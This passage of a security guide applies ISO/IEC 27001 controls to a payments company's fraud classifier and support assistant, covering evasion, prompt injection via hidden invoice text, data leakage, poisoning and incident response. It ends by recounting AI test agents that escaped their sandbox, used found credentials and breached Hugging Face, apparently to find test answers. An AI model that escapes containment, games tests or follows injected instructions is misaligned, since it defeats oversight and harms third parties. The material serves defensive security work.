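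Contract terms are the least troublesome measure for most customers. The company can forbid them to train competing models on its scores, resell the scores or share accounts. The terms should still allow a shop to compare the classifier with a rival product, since this is a legitimate way to check what it pays for. The terms bind only the people who agreed to them, so they are of little use against a stranger who has bought the logs. The company also has to discover a breach before it can act.

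Control 5.32 requires procedures to protect intellectual property rights, but it can't create rights that the law doesn't provide. Copyright may not help much against extraction. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or merely learning if copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs. A fraud score is even less likely to qualify for copyright than a paragraph of text, because it is a single number that a program calculated.

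Trade secret law may be more useful. The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects valuable secret information if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Records of access control, encryption and staff agreements can help to show that the holder took such steps. But the directive generally allows people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. As part of its procedures under control 5.32, the payments company should therefore have a lawyer draft the ban on copying in its customer contracts, and should record who accepted which version and when.

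## Protecting a model in use from hostile inputs and data leaks

People who can query a model can copy it, but they can also search for inputs it gets wrong, insert instructions into its input text, extract records from its training data, or overload it so that nobody else gets an answer. None of these attacks requires access to the stored weights, so controls on the weight file do little to prevent them.

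### How evasion works

Evasion means making a small change to an input in order to change the model's output. The two-feature fraud model from the extraction example shows how this works:

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Customers reject payments that score above 0.5, which means z is above zero. Suppose x₁ is the amount in thousands of euros and x₂ is the age of the buyer's shop account in hundreds of days.

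| Payment with a stolen card | x₁ | x₂ | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros, account 70 days old | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 130 euros, account 77 days old | 0.13 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.498 | Accepted |

The fraudster has given up 70 euros and waited a week. Each feature moved by only 0.07, but both changes lower the score, so their effects add up. If every feature can move by at most ε, the largest possible change in z is ε multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.07 × (2 + 1) = 0.21, just enough to bring z below zero.

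The more features a model has, the less an attacker needs to change each one. In a model with 200 features and an average weight of 1.5, again ignoring signs, the weights add up to 300. A payment with z = 3 scores 0.95, yet moving every feature by slightly more than 0.01 would get it accepted. A fraudster can't set all 200 features, but one who controls 20 of them needs to move each by only about 0.1.

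Although most modern classifiers don't have one fixed weight per feature, an attacker who has the model can calculate how its output responds to each feature of a particular input, and then change each one in the harmful direction. *Input threats*, part of a public AI security guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes this technique. It estimates that an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals typically needs thousands of queries, while one who knows them fully needs about a tenth as many. An attacker who develops the input on a similar model and then uses it on the real one needs no test queries.

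These estimates show that a limit designed against model extraction may not stop evasion. The allowance of 10,000 scores a day would delay a competitor for 50 days, but a fraudster who needs 5,000 scores can finish in one day. A fraudster who already has a copy of the classifier can search for as long as he likes without the company noticing.

### Why correcting the known cases isn't enough

When a programmer fixes a fault in ordinary software, the input that triggered it no longer does, and similar inputs usually don't either. The payments company could try the same approach by adding the 130-euro payment to its training data with the label "fraud". Suppose retraining raises the bias from 0.5 to 0.6. The payment now has z = 0.09 and a score of 0.522, so customers reject it. The fraudster then lowers the amount to 90 euros and waits four more days. This reduces z to −0.03, and customers accept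 the payment again.

Retraining moved the boundary between "fraud" and "legitimate", but any classifier has such a boundary, and some payments will always fall just on the wrong side of it. Moving it further would catch more of the fraudster's attempts but also reject more honest buyers whose payments look the same.

In adversarial training, the developer generates many evasion inputs and trains the model on them with the correct labels. OWASP recommends it but warns that it adds a lot of training work, works poorly on large and complex models, and may not help against new methods of attack. Filters for unusual inputs may miss evasion inputs, which attackers design to look normal.

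OWASP also lists the closest ISO/IEC 27002 controls for each defence. It made this comparison before ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, which also covers evasion.

| Defence | Nearest controls, according to OWASP | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting who may query the model | 5.3, 5.15, 5.16, 5.18, 8.3 | An attacker with an approved account |
| Logging and monitoring use | 8.15, 8.16 | Attack patterns that the security team doesn't know, since the controls don't describe them |
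| Limiting the number of queries | None | A search on a copy or a similar model |
| Detecting unusual inputs | None | Inputs that look normal |
| Rounding or hiding scores | None | An attacker who makes small changes and watches when the decision flips |
| Adversarial training | None | New methods of attack |

The company can also limit the money lost to a wrong score. It could advise shops to ask for a second confirmation of any payment above 500 euros from an account less than 100 days old, whatever the score. A fraudster who fools the classifier could then get at most 500 euros per payment without the confirmation until his account is 100 days old. The rule is crude and will annoy some honest buyers, but unlike the classifier, it has no hidden sensitivities for an attacker to find.

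### Why a language model can't separate instructions from data

Evasion causes a model to assess its input data wrongly, while prompt injection gives a language model new instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in something the model will read, such as an invoice that a merchant attaches to a support request. The invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the payments company's assistant to e-mail last month's payments to an outside address. The merchant may have received the invoice from somebody else and not know about the hidden text.

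Programmers can stop SQL injection, a similar attack on a database through a web form, by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can't run the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this remedy isn't available for language models. The program joins the system prompt, the user's question and the invoice into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Nothing in that process marks one part as a command and another as content.

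Developers can train a model to prioritize its system prompt, label outside text, or scan that text for suspicious instructions. All three make an attack less likely to work, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks programmers may never eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways.

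### What two large competitions found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read while working for somebody else. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one attack, a marketing e-mail got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

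Of about 272,000 attack attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. One template, which presented the exchange as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The models therefore seem to share a weakness, which probably comes from the way developers train them to follow instructions.

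Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers would seldom know as much. Dziemian and colleagues accordingly treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But an attacker can send more than one invoice. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of 500 succeeds with a probability of

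1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

An earlier competition also suggests that attacks are more likely to succeed when attackers keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempted direct and indirect attacks on 22 models, and the indirect attacks succeeded at a higher rate. In tests with a selected set of the attacks, a single query made models break the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours tested. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models. Newer models may resist better, but a company can hardly assume that no attack will succeed.

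### Limiting what the assistant may do

If some injections will succeed, the company needs to decide how much a successful one can do. Four controls in Annex A help it set those limits. The company can apply the access controls it uses for the weights (5.15, 8.2 and 8.3) to the assistant. Under control 8.26, it specifies and approves an application's security requirements when building or buying it, so it can write the limits down before anyone connects the assistant to other systems.

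| | Assistant with broad permissions | Assistant with narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | All 5,000 customers | Only the customer in the conversation |
| Refunds | Any amount | 50 euros, at most three a day per customer; a person approves anything more |
| E-mail | Any address | Only the address on file for that customer |
| Account settings | Can change them | Can't change them |
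| Worst result when a dishonest customer injects instructions | Every customer's records leak, and refunds have no limit | The customer sees their own records and collects 150 euros a day |

The model is equally easy to fool in both columns, but in the narrow version an ordinary program checks the model's requests before they reach the refund system. If an injected instruction makes the model request a refund of 5,000 euros, the program compares the amount with the limit and refuses. Writing "never refund more than 50 euros" in the system prompt would not have the same effect, because the system prompt is only more text in the model's input.

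David C passes on a rule for setting permissions, which is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person or organization has. The author of an unknown invoice has no right to see payment records, so a model reading the invoice shouldn't have access to them. The company could give the invoice to a separate model without any access, which returns only the invoice number, date and amount. A program checks that these are a number, a date and an amount before passing them to the assistant, so the hidden text never reaches the model that can issue refunds.

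OWASP gives a looser rule, the "Agentic Rule of Two". Unless a person supervises it, an agent should do at most two of three things in any one session: read untrusted input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The support assistant does all three. Taking away its ability to read attachments would satisfy David C's rule for invoices but not OWASP's, because customers' own messages are untrusted too.

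The ISO/IEC controls support all these limits but do not specifically require them. They were written for accounts whose purposes stay the same, but a hostile invoice can change what the assistant does while it keeps using the same valid account. ETSI's requirements are closer to these limits. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each permission.

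Narrow permissions also don't control what the assistant writes. An injected instruction could make it tell an honest merchant that the company's bank details have changed, and the merchant might then pay a criminal. Human approval can fail too, since a manipulated agent can give a harmless account of what it did, as the competition showed. The employee who approves a large refund should therefore see the amount and destination account that the refund program received, rather than the assistant's summary.

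### Recovering training data from a model

A model can also leak information it was not designed to store. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. It works because a model usually fits its training records slightly better than new ones. Suppose an attacker submits the exact details of a merchant's payment and gets a score of 0.99, while nearly identical invented payments score about 0.90. This suggests but does not prove that the merchant reported the payment as fraud.

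In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive details of the training data from the model's outputs. An attacker who knows most of a payment's details but not the cardholder's home country might try each country and see which gives the most confident score. Language models can also memorise text and repeat it word for word. If a support conversation used for fine-tuning contains "please refund me to account" followed by a number, a user who types the beginning of that sentence may receive the number.

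NIST points out that the more an attacker already knows, the more these attacks can extract, so someone with a customer's name and the date of a complaint has an advantage over a stranger. Query limits are a weak defence. OWASP estimates that membership inference can take a single query when the attacker has one person in mind, and that extracting sensitive data takes dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs. The company's limit of 10,000 queries a day would allow either.

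Annex A has three controls that reduce what there is to recover.

| Control | Use at the payments company | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5.34 Privacy and protection of personal data | Establishes which laws and contracts apply to support conversations, and whether the company may train on them at all | Doesn't specify how to test a model for leaks |
| 8.11 Data masking | Replaces names and account numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning | Details that identify someone indirectly, such as "the only violin shop in our village" |
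| 8.10 Information deletion | Removes old conversations and feedback that the company no longer needs | Whatever existing models have already learned from them |

Masking is the most reliable of these, since a model can't repeat an account number that wasn't in its training data. It suits the assistant, which can learn to answer questions about refunds just as well from text with placeholders. Masking is harder to use for the classifier, which needs many of the details in a payment. ETSI also recommends that developers evaluate a model's outputs to make sure users can't reconstruct its training data from them.

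### Why deleting a record doesn't change the weights

Deleting training data leaves a model's weights unchanged, because the weights are a result already calculated from that data. An average works the same way. If ten payments average 52 euros and the company deletes one payment of 160 euros from its list, the average in last month's report is still 52 until somebody recalculates it and gets 40.

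With an average, the company could subtract the deleted payment. But in training, the program adjusts the weights in many small steps, and each adjustment depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. Without the deleted record, all the later adjustments would have been slightly different, so there is no single amount to subtract.

The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the record. The payments company already retrains its classifier every week, which is enough if the record is left out and each run starts from fresh weights rather than last week's. The company must also delete older versions and checkpoints trained on the record, but it may need them if a release goes wrong. Keeping them for a fixed period, perhaps eight weeks, would be a reasonable compromise. For the assistant, the company can repeat the fine-tuning from the downloaded model, but it can't remove anything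 that the original publisher trained on.

### What differential privacy buys and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. During training, the program calculates each record's contribution to an adjustment separately, cuts it down to a fixed maximum size, adds the contributions together and then adds random noise calibrated to that maximum. The guarantee compares two training runs whose data differ only by one record. For any possible result,

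probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same holds the other way round. A smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure, which for 200,000 records should be far below one in 200,000.

Differential privacy limits how well any membership inference attack can work. If an attacker's test wrongly identifies 1 per cent of records from outside the training set as training data, it can correctly identify at most e^ε per cent of the real training records, ignoring δ.

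| ε | Largest share of training records that the test can identify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

At an ε of 8, the formal guarantee rules out very little, although an actual attack may do much worse than the limit allows.

The noise mainly hides rare patterns. Suppose each record can contribute at most 1 to an adjustment and the noise is typically around 10. The noise hardly matters if 1,000 records all push a weight in the same direction, but if only five merchants report a new kind of fraud, their combined contribution of 5 is lost in it. Repeating the step many times would average out some of the noise, but each repetition also weakens the privacy protection. This is a serious drawback for a fraud classifier, because customers pay for it to recognise fraud that is still rare. Calculating every contribution separately also makes training slower.

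Weekly retraining also weakens the guarantee. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so a record that stays in the training data for eight weeks at ε = 1 per week has a total ε of 8. Records from the same merchant add up in the same way, so a merchant with 75 records at ε = 0.1 each is protected only at ε = 7.5.

NIST lists differential privacy among the controls it is considering for predictive AI but doesn't suggest a value for ε. The payments company would probably do better to start with masking and shorter retention, and consider differential privacy only if tests show that the models still leak data.

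### Inputs that exhaust computing capacity

The fraud classifier does about the same amount of work for every payment, so overloading it takes many queries. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so a single request can take a lot of work if the answer is long. Suppose the assistant's servers produce 4,000 tokens a second and a normal answer has 200 tokens, which allows 20 answers a second. An attacker whose requests lead to answers of 8,000 tokens could use all of that capacity by sending one request every two seconds.

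| Situation | Average tokens per answer | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 200 | 20 |
| One request in 20 is hostile | 590 | 6.8 |
| The same, with answers limited to 1,000 tokens | 240 | 16.7 |

The hostile requests are only 5 per cent of the total, but they cut capacity by about two-thirds. A monitor that counts requests would show nothing unusual.

Under control 8.6, on capacity management, the company monitors its use of resources and adjusts them to current and expected needs. If it followed this literally, it could end up buying almost three times as many servers just to handle the attacker's requests. On rented servers that expand automatically, customers may notice no delay, and the attack first shows up in the bill. Capacity management should therefore be supplemented with limits per user, measured in tokens or computing time instead of requests. OWASP found no control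 for limiting query rates in ISO/IEC 27002, but ETSI requires developers who offer an interface to outside customers to mitigate attacks through it, and gives rate limits as an example.

Agents can also exhaust capacity by repeating the same step. An assistant that keeps looking up the same record because it fails to interpret the result may run for hours without any attacker. OWASP recommends limiting the number of tool calls and steps in each session, with a clean stop and an alert when the agent reaches the limit. NIST similarly warns that uncontrolled rounds of updating during training could amount to a self-inflicted denial of service. The payments company should also run the assistant and the classifier on separate servers, so that a long conversation with the assistant can't delay fraud scores.

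### Where information security ends

A wrong fraud score may result from evasion, a programming error or a model that isn't very good. ISO/IEC's definition of integrity includes accuracy, and the score is inaccurate in all three cases, so the definition doesn't settle which of them belong to information security.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers accidents as well as attacks, so requiring an attacker would be a clear test but would exclude some security problems. A more workable test is whether information reached someone who wasn't authorised to have it, someone or something interfered with the system's data or decisions, or authorised users lost access. If the approved model worked as its owners intended and the result was still poor, the problem is a matter for quality management or the wider management of AI.

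| Event at the payments company | Information security failure? |
|---|---|
| A fraudster adjusts a payment until the classifier passes it | Yes, of integrity |
| A bug swaps the labels "fraud" and "legitimate" | Yes, of integrity, although nobody intended it |
| The assistant tells an ordinary user another customer's account number | Yes, of confidentiality, although nobody attacked it |
| The classifier misses a new kind of fraud that wasn't in its training data | No, the model is inaccurate |
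| The classifier rejects honest buyers from one district too often, with no interference | No, the model is biased |
| A customer asks the assistant to write a convincing scam e-mail, and it does | Disputed |

The scam e-mail is hard to classify because no data leaked, the service stayed available, and the harm falls on strangers rather than on the company's own information. It is a security failure if the customer had to get around a restriction, but more a policy failure if the company never set one.

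Specialists disagree about such cases. ETSI treats AI security as a part of cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 27090 deals mainly with deliberate attacks that concern a system's owner, a focus that ISO27001security considers too narrow. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) note in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that people define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. Their definition of security covers unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, as well as accountability for what AI systems do. They define safety as ethical, reliable and fair behaviour by a system.

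Chang and colleagues nevertheless put both into a single framework, because attackers combine them. Someone might use prompt injection to get past a content filter and extract confidential training data in the same attack. This is a good reason for the two teams to work together, but a weaker one for merging the concepts. Cisco sells security products, and its comparison of frameworks shows only its own covering everything.

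For the payments company, the classification mainly determines who has to act. Retraining is the right response to a new kind of fraud, but if a fraudster has been probing the classifier, retraining alone gives him a new decision boundary to search. The security manager and the head of data science should therefore examine a run of wrong scores together when its cause is not yet known.

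## Monitoring, measuring and responding to incidents

Several of the payments company's controls work only if someone notices a problem. Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to check how well its security works, and controls 5.24 to 5.28 in Annex A cover what it does when an attack succeeds.

### What clause 9.1 asks for

Under clause 9.1, an organisation decides what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, when to do it and who does it. It also decides who analyses the results and when, and keeps records as evidence. The methods should give comparable and reproducible results.

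ISO/IEC 27004 gives guidance on the clause. The current edition (ISO, 2016) refers to the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, so a few clause numbers no longer match. A third edition is being drafted, and the German standards body DIN lists 15 September 2026 as the end of the public comment period (*ISO/IEC DIS 27004*, 2026).

ISO warns that measuring too many things costs money and can hide the important results. An organisation should therefore start by deciding what it needs to know. For example, a monthly count of software updates wouldn't help the payments company's board find out whether anyone would notice a poisoned classifier.

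The guidance lists seven roles, from the person who asks for a measurement to the person who reports the result, and an organisation can combine them. The payments company should at least have different people run a control and test it. It can collect data more often than it reports them. It should also set an end date for fine-tuning a new measure, or the measure can stay "in development" for years.

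### Measures of activity and measures of effect

ISO/IEC 27004 distinguishes performance measures, which show how far an organisation has carried out what it planned, from effectiveness measures, which show what difference this made to its security. Since clause 9.1 also uses "performance" in a broader sense, "activity" and "effect" are clearer names. The payments company might choose these five:

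| Measure | Kind | Where the figure comes from | How often | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of datasets with a named owner | Activity | Asset inventory | Every three months | Security manager |
| Share of training batches with the data owner's approval | Activity | Lineage records | Monthly | Risk manager |
| Success rate of a test poisoning | Effect | False records in an isolated copy of the week's batch | Monthly | Head of fraud operations |
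| Time until somebody notices a test extraction | Effect | A test account that sends queries as a copier would | Every three months | Head of platform operations |
| Time needed to return to an older classifier | Effect | Practice run | Twice a year | Head of data science |

Both activity measures could be at 100 per cent while seven out of ten test poisonings succeed, because the data owner may be approving every batch without being able to recognise a false report. It still makes sense to start with activity measures, since testing a control that nobody has put in place is a waste of time. ISO advises organisations to shift their effort to effectiveness measures once most performance measures stay at 100 per cent, but never to drop performance measures completely.

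Measuring how well a control works requires enough tests. If ten test poisonings all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because an attack with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 60 all fail, the limit is about 5 per cent. Running the screening program 60 times takes little computation, but training 60 test models may take much more, so the company could test the screening often and the whole process less often.

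The results also have to stay comparable from month to month, even though the classifier changes every week and the test attacks should change too. When an organisation changes its method, ISO suggests using the old and new methods in parallel for a time. The company could keep ten test attacks unchanged to track the trend and report results for new attacks separately, because a rise in the combined success rate might only mean that the testers have become more inventive.

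### An early framework for measuring back doors

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, applied ISO/IEC 27004 to back doors in neural networks, the kind of model generally used for recognising images. To measure the damage an attack does, they chose accuracy, average precision, average recall and the F1-score, which combines precision and recall. To measure the effort it takes, they chose the time, computing resources and number of steps an attacker needs.

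In the experiment, a network without any defences was trained to recognise German road signs, and half of the training images were poisoned. Accuracy was 0.94 with the original data and 0.06 with the poisoned data. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, including training, and used 9 per cent of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Schröder and Breier give the damage as 4.62, calculated by subtracting each of the four poisoned results from 1 and adding up the differences. Using their printed results, the differences add up to 3.89, and four numbers between 0 and 1 can't total more than 4. Accuracy still drops enough to support the conclusion about damage, but 4.62 is unsuitable as a benchmark.

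They wanted a single risk value but found no way to combine seconds, steps and hardware, so readers have to interpret the damage and the three kinds of effort separately. They also had no measurements of other attacks or of networks with defences, so they couldn't show whether 21 steps is a lot. The step count is also a weak measure because choosing a trigger and writing an optimisation program each count as one step.

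The payments company can learn from the framework's choice of attributes but shouldn't copy its measures. An attacker will hardly ever control half of the feedback. The paper also gives no separate figure for the poisoned network's accuracy on clean images, which a well-made back door leaves almost unchanged. The company therefore needs to measure both accuracy on ordinary payments and the attack's success rate on payments with the trigger. Later work has used simpler measures of this kind. In their 2026 chatbot test, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz compared the share of successful attacks before and after their changes, which shows directly whether a control helped.

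### Logging queries and training runs

Control 8.15 requires an organisation to produce, store, protect and analyse logs. Control 8.16 requires it to monitor its networks, systems and applications for unusual behaviour and look into possible incidents. Neither control mentions models, so the payments company has to decide what to record about them.

For each query, the company needs to log the account, the time, the model version, the payment's features and the score. At 500 bytes per query, 2 million scores a day produce one gigabyte of logs, which costs little to store. A better reason to delete the logs early is that they contain payment details. But if the company deletes everything after 30 days, it can't reconstruct an extraction that a competitor spread over 50 days. It could keep full logs for 30 days, then only daily summaries for each account for another year, such as the number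 of queries and the range of payments they covered.

For training runs, the lineage record already contains most of what the company needs. The log should add which account started the run and how many records the screening held back. The company can also have each new version of the model score the same 10,000 old payments as the previous one and count how many decisions change. If 150 to 250 usually change, 600 would be a reason to hold the release. It should also break the count down by type of shop, because 50 changes at electronics shops could go unnoticed in the total. This check can't find a back door whose trigger doesn't occur in those payments.

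Open Security Architecture links control 8.15 to NIST's controls on protecting logs and on responding when logging fails. In a machine-learning system, an administrator who can copy the weights shouldn't be able to delete the record of doing so, and a query log that stops for six hours should trigger an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose five of the company's 5,000 customers are extracting the classifier. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest customers.

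| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the model | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Honest | about 50 | about 4,945 | 4,995 |

The share of alarms that are right is

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 0.083

or about one in twelve. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 999 honest customers for every copier, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

A detector that caught all five copiers would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent, so the company should work on that rate first. It could also apply a second check to the flagged accounts. If this check keeps 80 per cent of the copiers and 5 per cent of the honest customers, 3.6 copiers and 2.5 honest customers remain. Most alarms are then correct, but the company catches only 72 per cent of the copiers.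 The calculation also assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both look mainly at the number of queries.

Running the detector every day produces more false alarms. If its mistakes were independent from day to day, it would flag about 1,300 honest customers (26 per cent) at least once in 30 days. In practice it would probably flag the same unusual shops repeatedly. The company can learn to recognise these shops but shouldn't exempt them permanently, since one of them might be a copier.

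The response to an alarm should depend on these figures. Automatically blocking every flagged account would stop four or five copiers, but it would also cut off about 50 honest customers, each worth 8,000 euros a year, or 400,000 euros in total. It would do much less harm to return "low", "medium" or "high" instead of exact scores until an analyst has checked the account. Checking all 54 flagged accounts takes 18 hours at 20 minutes each.

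The number of copiers is a guess. If there were 50 instead of five, nearly half the alarms would be correct, and if there were none, every alarm would be false. The company should record how each investigation ends, because it has no other way to find out which case applies.

### A suspected poisoning

The 40 false merchant accounts at the company began sending reports in week 22. On the Tuesday of week 30, the day after that week's training run, the clerk in merchant services reports the accounts again. This time the company has a plan, made under control 5.24, that sets out who receives reports like the clerk's, who may declare an incident and whom to call at night.

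Control 5.25 covers assessing the event and deciding whether it is an incident. An event is a sign that something may have gone wrong. It is an incident if it has harmed or could harm the organisation's information or operations. The criterion here should be whether the reports could have changed what the classifier does. A checklist written for ordinary intrusions might lead to the wrong decision, because every login was valid and nobody changed a stored record.

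The data scientists can test this within hours. They use the model versions from weeks 21 and 30 to score 200 bank-confirmed stolen-card payments, all from the kind of shop the 40 accounts reported on. If the older version catches 164 and the newer one 70, the security manager declares an incident. If both catch about 160, the company still removes the false reports and looks for a trigger, but it doesn't have to contact the managing director overnight.

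Before repairing anything, the company secures the evidence, as control 5.28 requires. It stops the next training run and all automatic deletion, then copies the feedback, training snapshots, weights and logs to storage that the investigators can read but not change. It records each file's fingerprint and who handled it. Deleting the false records immediately would destroy the best evidence of how the attackers worked.

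Automatic deletion can remove the clean version a company needs to restore. By week 30 the week 21 version is nine weeks old, so an eight-week limit on old versions would have deleted the company's last clean classifier just before the company needed it, even though the limit looks like a reasonable compromise with privacy. The company should keep versions for longer than it expects an attack to go unnoticed, or keep one version from each quarter for a year.

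### Why restoring a backup isn't enough

Control 8.13 covers backups, and the usual response to a broken payroll server under control 5.26 is to restore last night's copy. This works because the company usually knows when the damage happened and has a good copy from the day before. With poisoning, last night's backup contains the false reports and the model that learned from them, so even a successful restore brings both back.

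The version from week 21 is clean, but it was not trained on the fraud that has appeared since. If the poisoned version lets through an extra 20,000 euros of fraud a day, and the old one would miss 8,000 euros a day of newer fraud, going back saves 12,000 euros a day. If the old version would instead miss 30,000 euros a day, the company would do better to keep the current one in service and ask shops of the affected kind to confirm payments a second time until a repaired version is ready.

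To repair the classifier, the company has to find all the affected data. Investigators search for accounts with the same bank details, devices or wording as the first 40, and may find another dozen. If the 40 accounts together sent 3,000 reports in each of the nine weeks, the company has to remove 27,000 records.

Removing them still leaves the indirect effects. The poisoned versions accepted payments that a clean version would have rejected, and honest merchants then reported on those payments. Many of these reports are correct and useful, since they show fraud the classifier missed. Others are wrong because no cardholder has complained yet. The company should hold back recent reports on payments that versions 22 to 30 scored, unless a bank has confirmed the outcome.

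The new training run has to start from fresh weights or the weights from week 21. The company then repeats the test with the 200 confirmed payments. It can also have the repaired version score live payments for two days, without acting on those scores, and compare them with the scores from the version in service.

The support assistant is harder to recover. If the publisher of its language model planted a back door, every backup of the downloaded file contains it, and repeating the fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it. The company would then need a different model, which it should choose and test before an incident happens.

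Customers need to know which dates and kinds of payment the poisoning affected, because they acted on the scores. If the company sends a shop a list of its own payments that the repaired classifier scores very differently, the shop can stop deliveries or check accounts. A notice such as "We experienced a data quality issue" doesn't give the shop enough information to do this. The company may have to tell customers before the investigation is complete, so it should also state in the first message what it doesn't know yet.

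Under control 5.27, the company uses the incident to improve its controls. The most useful figure is probably the roughly eight weeks between the first false report and its discovery. The clerk had noticed the accounts much earlier, so a clear rule about who must answer such a ticket might have helped more than a better filter.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a hub where developers publish and download models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline that Hugging Face later published, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

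Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) followed on 16 July. The attackers had reached internal datasets, several clusters of machines and credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software packages were clean. It was still examining whether the breach affected customers' data, and it didn't yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. According to the later timeline, they accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and some operational metadata about searches.

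Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds a useful caution: that no unauthorised software change reached users doesn't mean the agents had no ability to make one. A company that relied on the hub therefore had good reason to do its own checks. Suppose the payments company had downloaded its assistant's language model from Hugging Face. On 16 July, it would have had to treat the disclosure as an event and check four things:

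- **Access tokens.** Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity. The company also has to find the copies of old tokens in notebooks and scripts.
- **Downloaded files.** A model downloaded in May, with an unchanged fingerprint, can't contain anything the agents did in July. For later downloads, the company compares the file with a fingerprint from before the intrusion or with the publisher's own.
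- **Automatic downloads.** If the assistant's servers fetch the model from the hub whenever they start, the company has to find out which version each server loaded. It should then fix the version, so that a change on the hub can't reach customers unseen.
- **Private material.** If the company kept its fine-tuned assistant or support conversations on the hub, it has to assume for the time being that someone may have read them. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties directly.

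The publisher's account also needs checking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access. Anyone with such a credential could replace a model in the account it belongs to without breaking into the hub. The model's change history shows whether it was altered in the relevant weeks.

Both companies' accounts also offer lessons about response. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. These warnings resemble the clerk's ticket at the payments company, on a much larger scale.

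OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring knowing about this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The payments company could adopt this rule for training runs, where a pause leaves last week's classifier in service. It would be a bad rule for customer accounts, because eleven out of twelve alarms are false.

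Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used a model on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It is sensible to choose such a model in advance as part of the incident plan under control 5.24.

### Treating AI agents as identities

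Organisations often let an agent work under an employee's account or a shared technical account. If the payments company's assistant works this way, the log records refunds from every conversation under the same name, and nobody can withdraw one session's access without cutting off the others. Like the training and scoring programs, each agent should have its own identity under control 5.16, with an owner and credentials that expire when the task ends. The company can then assign the assistant's narrow permissions to that identity and review them under control 5.18, as it would a person's.

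The July breach shows why listing an agent's own permissions isn't enough. OpenAI hadn't given the agents internet access, but it had let them use an internal service that had internet access. The company should therefore check what an agent could make each connected system do, and limit that system too. It should also search for passwords and tokens the agent could reach, since the agents in July used credentials that nobody had issued to them.

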